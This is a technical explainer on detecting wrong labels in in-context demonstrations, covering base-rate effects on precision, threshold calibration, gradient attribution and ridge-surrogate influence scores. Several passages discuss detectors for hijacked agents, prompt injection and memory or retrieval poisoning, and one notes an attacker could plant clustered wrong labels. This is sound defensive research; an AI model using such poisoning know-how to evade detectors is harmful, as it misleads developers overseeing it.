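The precision of a detector depends on how many of the examples are bad. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad examples and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 200 of 1,000 examples are bad, it flags 180 bad and 80 good ones, so its precision is 69%. If only 10 are bad, it flags 9 bad and 99 good ones, so its precision is 8%. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it is calculated by comparing one bad example with one good one at a time. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this drop in precision to the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to forget how rare a condition is when reading a test result.

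On a clean prompt of twenty examples, this detector raises two false flags on average. If false flags are independent, 88% of clean prompts get at least one. If 1% of examples are bad, at least half of the detector's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.9% of the good examples.

The 20% error rate in the usual experiment therefore favours the detector. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, cite estimates that 1–5% of labels in common benchmarks are wrong, and occasionally as many as 20%. At a 5% error rate, the same detector's precision would be 32%.

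Detectors of attacks already have this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. For a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text a model reads, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that precision falls from 89% to 7% when the number of harmless texts per injection rises from 9 to 999.

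A detector's score also depends on which good examples it is tested on. The hijacking detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the non-attacks were ordinary runs, but 3.9% if they were all "hard" ones, which it flags more often. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false alarms were measured in an early test only on sessions that contained poison but in which the attack failed. The detector flagged 41.2% of 4,160 ordinary sessions, because in effect it flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending an email. For demonstrations, the hard cases are unusual examples with correct labels, such as a sarcastic review. Tests that flip labels at random rarely report false flags on these separately.

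### Setting a threshold without known bad examples

A developer can set the detector's threshold on clean data by scoring prompts whose examples someone has checked and picking the value that only 1% of the good examples exceed. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a study of poisoned passages in retrieved text, calibrated its detectors this way on clean contexts and kept the thresholds fixed when it added the poisoned passages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that choosing the threshold on the same harmless data used for the test favours the detector.

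To limit false alarms per prompt, the developer can record the highest score in each clean prompt and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. About one clean prompt in twenty then raises an alarm. This method requires at least a few hundred checked prompts, and the developer probably has to repeat it whenever the model or the prompt length changes. It doesn't measure how many bad examples the detector will catch.

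Planted errors can be used to set the detector's threshold. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) introduced a version for training data. With N examples in c classes, it moves N/(c + 1) randomly chosen examples into an extra class, so that their labels are certainly wrong. It then sets the threshold to flag 99% of these planted errors, and repeats the procedure with a different random set to check the examples it had relabelled. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) instead sets the threshold at the planted errors' average score, and calls the strategy partly heuristic. This threshold is much stricter, and would miss about half of any real errors that score like the planted ones.

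In a prompt with twenty examples and two classes, this recipe would relabel about seven of them, which could change the task the model infers. Planting one error in each of many prompts seems safer. Both methods plant random errors, and a threshold that catches those may miss subtler mistakes.

Confident Learning, a widely used method for finding label errors in training data, sets its thresholds from the data. The threshold for each class is the average probability that a model gives that class, over the examples with that label. The method flags an example as a likely error if, among the classes whose probabilities exceed their thresholds, the most probable one differs from the example's label. On images with real annotators' labels, Pickler and colleagues found that this rule missed 55% of the errors. They missed 45% when they instead ranked the images by a margin score and inspected as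 many as the rule had flagged.

A maintainer who can check examples by hand may not need a threshold. They can estimate the number of errors from a random sample, then inspect that many examples from the top of the ranking, or twice as many. Chong and colleagues tried both on four datasets with known errors, using a small group of language models trained on each task. Inspecting the estimated number found 38–66% of the errors, and inspecting twice as many found 65–88%.

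### Two indirect tests

Some evaluations measure how closely a score that takes little compute agrees with exhaustive leave-one-out scores, usually as a rank correlation, without counting the bad examples it finds. Benihaddadene and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness. It is a sensible test of an approximation, but leave-one-out scores can themselves be poor at finding wrong labels. In *DETAIL*'s experiment they did little better than random selection, so a score that matched them perfectly would have been almost useless for that purpose.

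In the tables that Benihaddadene and colleagues studied, a score could also agree much more closely with leave-one-out than another score did, yet detect corrupted labels only slightly better. On one model, self-influence had a correlation of 0.67 with leave-one-out and query influence only 0.33, but their AUROCs for corrupted labels were 0.89 and 0.86. Leave-one-out itself reached 0.80, lower than both of these approximations to it.

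The other indirect test removes the worst-scoring examples and measures accuracy on new queries, ideally compared with removing the same number at random. Xie and colleagues also ran it in reverse, building a prompt from the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples. Measuring accuracy this way comes closest to what a developer wants, but a gain doesn't show that the removed examples were bad. *DETAIL*'s comparison of methods removed ten of twenty examples. With five corrupted labels, as in its removal experiments, at least half of the removed examples had correct labels. Removal can also help by changing the balance between classes, or because even correct examples lower the model's accuracy, as they did for Decider Flash on the Scottish leases.

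A failure to improve is just as ambiguous, since a detector gets no credit for finding a wrong label that the model ignores.

### Loss, logit or margin

A score also depends on which property of the answer it measures. A logit is the raw number a model gives an option before it converts the numbers into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability, and the margin is the correct option's logit minus the highest other logit. These measures can give opposite results for the same demonstration. Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct option and 3 for the wrong one with a demonstration in the prompt, and 4 and 1 without it. Removing the demonstration lowers the correct option's logit, which makes the demonstration look helpful. But removing it also widens the margin from 2 to 3 and cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.05, which makes it look harmful.

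With two options, the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so loss and margin rank demonstrations identically for any single query. With more options the rankings can differ, because the loss depends on every competing option, while the margin depends only on the strongest one.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice, using training data rather than demonstrations. They define influence by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change made to an example, and the process that turns this change into a new model. Two exact calculations that differ in any of these choices can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong.

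In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on 45,000 pictures in ten classes, with 20% of the labels flipped. The training pictures were then ranked by their estimated harm to the classifier's performance on 5,000 trusted pictures. Two methods for estimating this harm are TracIn, which sums gradient products over several stages of training, and LiSSA, which approximates the classical influence function.

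| Method | Quantity measured | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision, top 1% | Precision, top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.50 | 0.35 | 81% | 54% |
| TracIn | Logit | 0.72 | 0.60 | 97% | 83% |
| TracIn | Margin | 0.60 | 0.47 | 90% | 70% |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.76 | 0.54 | 96% | 65% |
| LiSSA | Logit | 0.64 | 0.42 | >99% | 49% |
| LiSSA | Margin | 0.74 | 0.59 | 99% | 78% |

Switching from loss to logit greatly improved TracIn and made LiSSA worse on most measures. AUROC can be misleading on its own. In the table, TracIn with the loss has an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, yet 81% of the examples in its top 1% were mislabelled, so it would be very useful to a maintainer who checks only the top of the list.

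Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations. In 500 examples the answer was wrong, and in another 500 the explanation belonged to a different question. Scores based on the answer's logit or margin found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94. Scores based on the loss over the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13, about the level of random selection. The explanation loss was better at finding the mismatched explanations, where one method had an AUPRC of 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer margin.

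A similar choice arises for demonstrations with long answers. Averaging the loss over a whole worked solution could easily hide one wrong final number, but nobody has yet repeated these experiments on prompts.

### Random flips, annotators' errors and poison

Most of the evidence on detectors comes from labels flipped at random. Chong and colleagues compared these flips with errors built from real disagreements between annotators, on a task of tagging the words in tweets. They trained a language model on the noisy data and looked at its loss on each label. The randomly flipped labels had distinctly high losses, but the losses on human errors varied widely, and many were no higher than those on correct labels. In a set of film reviews, the losses on errors confirmed by crowd workers also overlapped with those on correct labels. Human mistakes depend on the text, so a model can learn them as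 if they were part of the task.

Pickler and colleagues found a similar gap with images. When 20% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 dataset were flipped at random, their most consistent method missed 7% of the errors if it flagged as many images as there were errors. On the same images with labels from human annotators, it missed 23% when 9% of the labels were wrong and 13% when 40% were wrong. On a set of food photographs with real errors, it missed 35%.

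In a task with two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label, so how realistic a test is depends on which examples are mislabelled. With more classes, it also depends on which wrong labels they are given. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) includes a harder kind of artificial noise, in which each wrong label is the incorrect class to which a trained model assigns the highest probability. Prompt experiments could easily adopt this method. It would also test detectors on more damaging errors, since Bodner found that plausible wrong labels did more damage than random ones.

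Scoring a detector on real errors is difficult because people disagree about what counts as an error. Chong and colleagues had crowd workers re-examine 1,000 Amazon reviews that Confident Learning had flagged. Under the original procedure, workers had rejected the existing label in 732 cases. With stricter checks against careless or fraudulent workers, the number fell to 510. The detector's measured precision therefore fell from 73% to 51%, although the detector had not changed.

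Neither kind of noise tests a detector against every kind of poison. Flipped labels don't test whether it can find clean-label poison, and its result with one planted example may be a poor guide to its result with five. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, two scores that compare the retrieved passages with one another had an AUROC of 0.999 when one passage was poisoned. When all five were poisoned, no clean passage was left for comparison, and the AUROC fell to 0.46. Another score's AUROC fell to 0.000, meaning it ranked every poisoned context as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing that score would have given a perfect result, but the paper did not do this because it would have meant tuning the detector on the attack it was supposed to detect.

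## Scores from gradients with respect to the prompt's tokens

A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so developers can't use the classical influence function to distinguish between demonstrations. The most direct alternative is to differentiate the answer's probability with respect to the prompt. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A developer can calculate how much the answer's probability would change if one embedding were slightly different, then add up the results for all the tokens in a demonstration to score it.

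Researchers call these input attribution or saliency methods. They require access to the model's internals, so they don't work on models available only as an online service.

### From gradients to token scores

Let X = (x₁, …, x_T) be the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and p(y | X) the probability the model gives to the answer y. The gradient for token j is

gⱼ = ∂p(y | X) / ∂xⱼ

It has one entry for each number in the embedding. One run of the model and one backward pass, which traces the derivatives back through the layers, give the gradients for all the tokens at once. The simplest way to turn a gradient into a score is the gradient norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

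GN(j) = ‖gⱼ‖₁

A high gradient norm means that the answer is sensitive to this token. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Gradient times input does have a sign:

GI(j) = gⱼ · xⱼ

One score multiplies each entry of a token's embedding by the gradient of the probability with respect to that entry, then sums the products. The sum estimates how far the probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the probability changes linearly. Some versions instead take the mean of the products or the square root of their summed squares. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares these two options. The mean keeps the sign, but positive and negative products can cancel.

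A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores above are zero, even though removing the input by setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

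Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input X′ to the actual one:

IG(j) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂p(y | X′ + α(X − X′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the tokens add up to p(y | X) − p(y | X′). This property is called completeness.

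Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, one going from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the input that ends at 1. Another method, based on Shapley values, averages each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs, and it gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues think the choice between the methods is somewhat subjective. The choice matters when two demonstrations in a prompt establish a rule only together.

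The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. These don't correspond to any real text, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. The computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference in output, so if they don't, the developer should use more steps.

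Like leave-one-out scores, plain gradient scores shrink when the model is confident. With two possible answers, the gradient of the probability p of one answer equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin, and this factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

### From tokens to demonstrations

The usual score for a demonstration is the sum of its token scores. If token scores can't be negative, longer demonstrations tend to score higher. A 60-token review with an average token score of 0.01 gets 0.60, while a 10-token review with an average of 0.04 gets only 0.40.

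Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but creates a different problem. A wrong label is often a single token, and averaging it with a long review can hide it. Taking the highest token score avoids both problems but makes the result depend on one possibly noisy number. *AttnTrace* (2025), which scores passages by attention weights, averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each passage as a compromise. Scoring training data raises a similar problem. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes LESS, a method that compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size, so that long answers don't score higher just because they are long.

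Signed token scores can cancel when they are summed over a demonstration. In the film-review prompt, the third demonstration is "A sweet, sharp and very funny comedy" with the label "negative". If the words of the review raise the probability of "positive" for the query by as much as the label lowers it, the sum is zero and the demonstration looks irrelevant. The demonstration is wrong because its label doesn't match its review, and a sum of separate token scores has no term for the combination of the two.

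### Attention weights and LIME

Attention weights are an even simpler source of scores, because the model already computes them. They determine how much information each position in the text takes from every other position, but a high weight doesn't show what that information was or whether it made the answer more likely. *Tokengeist* (2026) notes that the weights tend to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens. It found that two attention-based methods worked better when scoring whole sentences than single words, probably because averaging over a sentence reduces the effect of those tokens.

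LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the prompt, for example with some words missing, and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the output from the words present, and uses the coefficients as scores. The quality of the scores depends on the number of copies, and each copy requires a run of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues note that small alterations may never leave a flat region of the output, and LIME then has the same weakness as a plain gradient.

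### A test with one decisive example

In an ordinary prompt, nobody knows which demonstration the model relied on, so a wrong attribution is hard to recognise. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, built prompts in which the correct attribution is known. In one task, demonstrations that turn "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh" fit both doubling the letters and adding two. Only one demonstration, which turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should rank this example first, or at least in the top two, since the model has to compare it with another example.

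Four other tasks had the same structure. In one, the answer depended either on whether the verb ended in "-ing" or on whether the sentence began with "The". A sixth task only required the model to look up a value from earlier in the prompt. Each task had 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations per prompt. The models were Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. Ye and colleagues first trained the models on the tasks, then scored only the prompts that the models answered correctly. For most methods, they used the difference between the probabilities of the correct answer and the answer under the rival rule.

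Input erasure, which blocks the model's attention to one demonstration and measures the change, generally found the decisive example most often. The test favours this method because removing the decisive example makes the task ambiguous. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm did best on most of the six tasks, and integrated gradients did worst on all of them. Attention weights generally did poorly. Picking the demonstration whose spelling was closest to the query's was a fairly strong baseline, though the gradient norm often beat it. No method worked well on three of the tasks, including the one with "-ing".

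Integrated gradients may do badly because of the path it takes from zero to the prompt's embeddings. For a single word such as "excellent", the points along the path may still represent weaker degrees of praise. But Ye and colleagues suggest that when a whole prompt is scaled up from zero, the intermediate points may no longer describe the same task, so their gradients provide little information about the real prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, using padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, as the baseline gave worse results than using zeros.

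Integrated gradients can work better on other tasks. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found them the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. It looked for influential tokens, while Ye and colleagues looked for an influential example, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Prompting the model to name the most helpful demonstration showed the opposite trend, and worked well for large models on the lookup task. On Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy of the gradient methods held steady or rose between 10 and 100 demonstrations, even though a random guess becomes ten times less likely to be right. The model's own explanations got steadily worse over the same range. All six models are small by 2026 standards, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. If the trend with size continues, gradient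 scores would be less reliable on current models, but this range of sizes is weak evidence for that.

Erasure also often missed the decisive example. One reason is that a model without this example defaults to one rule. In a task where the answer was either the letter in a fixed position or the odd letter out, Gemma-2-2B without it almost always chose the fixed position, so it was right 98.0% of the time when that rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when it wasn't. Erasing the decisive example therefore often changed nothing, and erasure ranked it first in only 56.0% of cases. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also answered half of the letter-adding questions correctly without the decisive example, yet erasure ranked it first in 92.2% of them. Presumably the deletion lowered the model's confidence there even when the answer stayed the same.

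Attribution was much harder when the model wrote out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues repeated the letter-adding task, in a version with words and numbers, on an instruction-trained Gemma-2-27B that reasoned before answering. The prompts had ten demonstrations, so a random ranking would put the decisive one first 10% of the time and in the top two 20%.

| Method | Ranked first | In the top two | Share of score on the reasoning |
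| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Gradient times input | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

When a model writes out its reasoning first, its final answer can depend mostly on that text, and the demonstrations affect the answer indirectly, through the reasoning. A score computed only for the final answer misses this indirect effect, so a developer using a reasoning model would also have to trace the influence back through the reasoning.

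On some tasks, every method except gradient times input tended to give higher scores to examples at the beginning or end of the prompt. These methods could therefore miss a faulty example in the middle.

### Long prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution on prompts that consist mostly of irrelevant text. They hid one sentence in it, such as the password to an invented place, and asked the model for the password. Only the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question should receive a substantial score. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on these parts. The test included six established methods and a baseline that gives every token the same score. These are the hit ratios for Mistral-7B, in percent, by approximate prompt length:

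| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP (Shapley values) | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| TDD (token distributions) | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| AtMan (altered attention) | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 (linear model on attention) | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

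At 10,000 tokens, every method put at least 94% of its score on irrelevant text. The results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On Llama-2-7B with 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. In a heat map of AT2's scores, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that learns how much extra attention each token would need to make the answer more likely. At 10,000 tokens, it put only 15.4% of its score on relevant text.

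The hit ratio is a harsh measure because the tiny scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. The relevant text makes up only 0.7% of a 10,000-token prompt, so the hit ratios imply that a relevant token got about eight times the score of an irrelevant one from AT2, and 1.6 times from the gradient norm. Ranking single tokens can still be useful when the hit ratio is low. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts for Qwen3-14B. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 79.6% using the gradient norm and 45.5% using the baseline without attribution. With 90% deleted, it was 41.0% and 3.6%.

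Summing scores over whole demonstrations makes the problem worse. If a relevant demonstration's tokens score 1.6 times as high on average as an irrelevant one's, the irrelevant demonstration needs to be only 60% longer to match its total. Ye and colleagues may have seen no decline with 100 demonstrations because theirs were short and mostly similar in length, and because they counted only whether the decisive one ranked near the top, regardless of its share of the total score.

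### Removing the lowest-scoring demonstrations

*DETAIL* applied its removal test, which deletes the worst-scoring 10 of 20 demonstrations, to integrated gradients and LIME. It summed the token scores in each demonstration, using 20 validation examples, and then measured accuracy on 120 new queries:

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
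| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 0.458 | 0.476 | 0.469 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film-review sentiment) | 0.442 | 0.435 | 0.457 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.379 |

With standard errors of about 0.02, neither method did measurably better than removing demonstrations at random. Integrated gradients took 8 to 20 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor, and LIME took 4 to 10. *DETAIL* attributes the failure to the methods' design, since both score single tokens and work poorly on whole demonstrations. The two sentiment tasks are weak evidence, because the model's accuracy on them was below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. But the methods also didn't help on Subj, where the model did better than chance. Benihaddadene and colleagues tested integrated gradients at finding corrupted labels on one model for tabular data and measured an AUROC of only 0.60.

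### Influential examples and bad examples

Better token scores would not necessarily solve this problem, because a wrong label can raise or lower a demonstration's influence. *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared scores before and after flipping all four labels in a film-review prompt. In GPT-2, integrated gradients scores fell for an average of 3.35 of the 4 labels, and the mean score fell for all 20 test reviews. In the much larger InstructGPT, LIME gave the flipped labels higher scores for 16 of the 20 reviews, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

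Liu and colleagues expected this contrast, because larger models are more likely to follow labels that contradict their training. But they changed the method along with the model, and ran LIME with only five altered copies per prompt. They also flipped every label at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether one wrong label would stand out among correct ones. If the contrast is real, a maintainer would have to look for wrong labels at the bottom of the ranking for one model and at the top for another.

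Corrupted text may often rank at the bottom by score. When Liu and colleagues replaced words such as "funny" with neutral ones in GPT-2's prompts, the replacements had lower scores than the original words in all 20 cases. A demonstration that contains a cookie notice instead of a review could similarly have little influence on the answer, in which case a search for the most influential examples would miss it.

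The highest-scoring demonstration can be the best one. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a perfect method would rank the decisive example first. A maintainer who deleted that example as suspicious would remove the only evidence for the correct rule. The gradient norm makes this mistake easy because it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

The letter task also shows that the prompt alone may not be enough to tell a bad example from a decisive one. Suppose the intended rule was to double the letters, but somebody typed "vvvvv" instead of "vvvvvv" as the answer for "vvv". The prompt would be identical if the rule were to add two letters and this were the only example that showed it. Any score that depends only on the model, the prompt and the model's answer must therefore be the same in both cases. A query with a known answer can distinguish them. An accurate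 signed score would be negative if "i" should become "ii", because the example counts against that answer, and positive if "i" should become "iii".

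## Influence functions on a regression fitted to hidden states

A small model that predicts each label from its input can capture the mismatch between an input and a wrong label, which a sum of token scores misses. A wrong label produces a large prediction error. *DETAIL* fits this small model to the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The small model's parameters depend on the demonstrations, so the classical influence function applies.

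The slides for the *DETAIL* conference talk illustrate the problem with a prompt of five sums: 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 5 = 7, 4 + 2 = 8, 10 − 3 = 7 and 42 + 2 = 44. Suppose we fit the rule "u times the first number plus v times the second" to all five by least squares, treating 10 − 3 as 10 + (−3). The best rule misses the third answer by 1.84 and each of the others by less than 0.4, so the wrong answer stands out even though it was included in the fit. The paper's experiments are all classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels.

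### Computing the scores

The procedure takes one run of the language model and some matrix algebra:

1. Run the whole prompt through the model and keep the hidden states of one layer.
2. For each demonstration i, take the state at the last token before its label. In *DETAIL*'s prompts the label follows "Output:", so this token is the colon. Call the state mᵢ.
3. If the states are long (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B), shorten each one to about 1,000 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. This step is optional.
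4. Write each label as a list yᵢ that has a 1 for its own class and a 0 for every other class.
5. Fit a ridge regression that predicts yᵢ from mᵢ, and compute the scores from it.

The regression is the ridge surrogate. It finds the coefficients B that minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖Bᵀmᵢ − yᵢ‖² + (λ/2)‖B‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large coefficients, with λ setting its strength. The solution has a closed form, so there is no training loop:

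B = H⁻¹ Σᵢ mᵢyᵢᵀ, where H = Σᵢ mᵢmᵢᵀ + λI

Each demonstration then has a residual rᵢ = Bᵀmᵢ − yᵢ, which is the gap between the surrogate's prediction and the label in the prompt. It also has a leverage hᵢ = mᵢᵀH⁻¹mᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the prediction for this demonstration depends on its own label. Benihaddadene and colleagues, who use the same surrogate for tables, derive the self-influence Tᵢ and the influence sᵢ on a query q as

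Tᵢ = hᵢ ‖rᵢ‖²

sᵢ(q) = (m_qᵀH⁻¹mᵢ)(r_q · rᵢ)

These come straight from the classical formula. Giving demonstration i a little extra weight ε shifts B by −εH⁻¹mᵢrᵢᵀ, and sᵢ(q) is the rate at which the loss at the query falls as a result. Using the demonstration itself as the query gives Tᵢ. (*DETAIL*'s own scores also include the slope of the penalty, which can reverse the ranking.)

In the self-influence formula, the residual provides the evidence about the label. The leverage is high for a demonstration whose hidden state points in a direction that few others share, so an unusual review gets a higher score than a typical one with the same residual. In the query formula, the first factor measures the similarity between the demonstration and the query, giving less weight to directions that many demonstrations share. The second factor is positive if the surrogate's errors on the two have the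 same sign. More weight on the demonstration then corrects both errors, so the demonstration counts as helpful.

The formulas also explain why *DETAIL* uses self-influence to find wrong labels and query influence to prune prompts. A mislabelled example about a war film gets a large residual whatever the queries are about, so self-influence can reveal it. Its influence on a query about a comedy may be close to zero because the two hidden states have little in common, so query influence could miss it. Pruning depends more on how examples affect the queries the prompt will be used for, which query influence measures.

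An example can have high self-influence without being mislabelled. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) computed self-influence for a standard set of handwritten digits without planting any errors. The images it singles out include two 3s that look more like 8s, two 7s that could be 4s or 9s, and a 2 that is barely legible. These are reasonable images for a person to check, but deleting them automatically would remove hard examples whose labels may be right.

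### An example with five demonstrations

Suppose a hidden state is a single number, +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and the label is also +1 or −1. There are five demonstrations and λ is 1, so H is 5 + 1 = 6 and every leverage is 1/6. If one label is wrong, the product of state and label is +1 four times and −1 once, so the products sum to 3 and the coefficient is 3/6 = 0.5. For a favourable review the surrogate predicts 0.5, an error of 0.5 if the label is correct and 1.5 if it is wrong. The self-influence is 2.25/6 = 0.375 for the wrong label and 0.25/6 ≈ 0.042 for each correct one.

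The table repeats the calculation with more wrong labels, and adds each demonstration's influence on a query whose label is known to be right.

| Wrong labels | Coefficient | Self-influence, wrong | Self-influence, correct | Query influence, wrong | Query influence, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.042 | −0.125 | 0.042 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.17 | 0.227 | 0.116 | −0.162 | 0.116 |
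| 3 of 5 | −0.17 | 0.116 | 0.227 | −0.162 | 0.227 |

With two wrong labels, self-influence still ranks them first, but the gap shrinks from a factor of nine to a factor of two. With three, the coefficient changes sign, and the surrogate classifies favourable reviews as negative. The two correct demonstrations then get the highest scores, so deleting the top two would leave a prompt in which every label is wrong.

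Adjusting the penalty or the hidden states cannot fix this, because nothing in the prompt marks the minority as correct, but a trusted label can. In the last two columns, the wrong demonstrations have negative query influence in every row, including the one where they are the majority. A maintainer who suspects that most of a prompt is bad should therefore check a few queries by hand and rank the demonstrations by query influence.

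A residual depends mainly on demonstrations with similar hidden states, so correct labels probably need to be the majority among similar demonstrations, not just across the whole prompt. If only three of twenty reviews are sarcastic, two wrong labels among those three could be enough to make the third, correct label look wrong. The random errors in *DETAIL*'s detection test would rarely produce such clusters, but an attacker could create one deliberately, and a retriever that picks similar examples could create one by accident.

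### Which hidden states to use

*DETAIL* uses the hidden states from a middle layer because earlier work found that, over successive layers of a transformer, information from the words of a demonstration collects at the tokens around its label. In a comparison of layers in Vicuna-7B, later layers gave consistently good results, both for finding wrong labels and for predicting the effect of removing demonstrations.

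The position also matters because a language model processes text from left to right, so the state at the colon contains information about the review but none about the label that comes next. If the regression used the state at the label token, it could recover the label directly from the state, and a wrong label might fit as well as a correct one. *DETAIL* used the colon in all its experiments to keep label information out of the state. It compared the two positions only on the removal of demonstrations, where both worked.

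The state at the colon contains information about earlier demonstrations and their labels, so the score depends on the order of the demonstrations, as the model's answers do. Deleting demonstration 3 would therefore change the hidden states of all the later ones, but the formula leaves this effect out because the surrogate holds those states fixed.

Benihaddadene and colleagues measured how much removing one row changes the other rows' representations in a model for tables. Removing one row from a context of 8,192 changed them by a median of about 0.24%, and removing one from 512 changed them by 2.9%. The change roughly doubled each time the context halved, and was 1.6 to 1.8 times as large when the removed row had a wrong label. Continuing the trend down to 20 demonstrations would give a change of about 75%, though a trend measured on tables can't be safely extrapolated to text. In short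 prompts, the surrogate's scores are thus probably poor estimates of how removing a demonstration would change the surrogate's own hidden states and predictions, even if they rank wrong labels well.

Any text encoder can turn a review into a list of numbers, so the regression could also be fitted without hidden states. *DETAIL* tried this with embeddings from a separate encoder when pruning prompts. Accuracy was lower than with hidden states on three datasets and about the same on the fourth. The hidden states therefore seem to contain something useful that is specific to the model or the prompt, although this doesn't show that the model performs a regression of its own.

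### Projection and penalty

The random matrix in step 3 has independent entries drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d′, where d′ is the new length. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some projection of this size approximately preserves the distances between a limited number of points. For 20 demonstrations and d′ = 1,000, squared distances change by at most about 16%. On Vicuna-7B, the AUROC for finding wrong labels levelled off at around 1,000 dimensions. The calculation took about 0.3 seconds up to that size, and the time rose steeply beyond it. *DETAIL* reports a tenfold speedup from projection.

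However, a developer can avoid the projection. Inverting H is slow because H has as many rows as the hidden state has entries, but a standard identity expresses every quantity in the formulas through the products mᵢ · mⱼ between demonstrations, which form a matrix of only 20 by 20. *DETAIL* already uses this identity to fit the coefficients. Using it for the scores as well would make the calculation almost instant, even with the full hidden states.

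The penalty λ is harder to choose, and *DETAIL* says there is no general rule for setting it. For query influence, it uses 1.0 on language models and 0.01 on a small custom transformer, on the grounds that longer hidden states make overfitting more likely. For detecting wrong labels, it uses 10⁻⁹ because, it argues, H records how much the demonstrations vary in each direction, and a large λ obscures the smaller variations.

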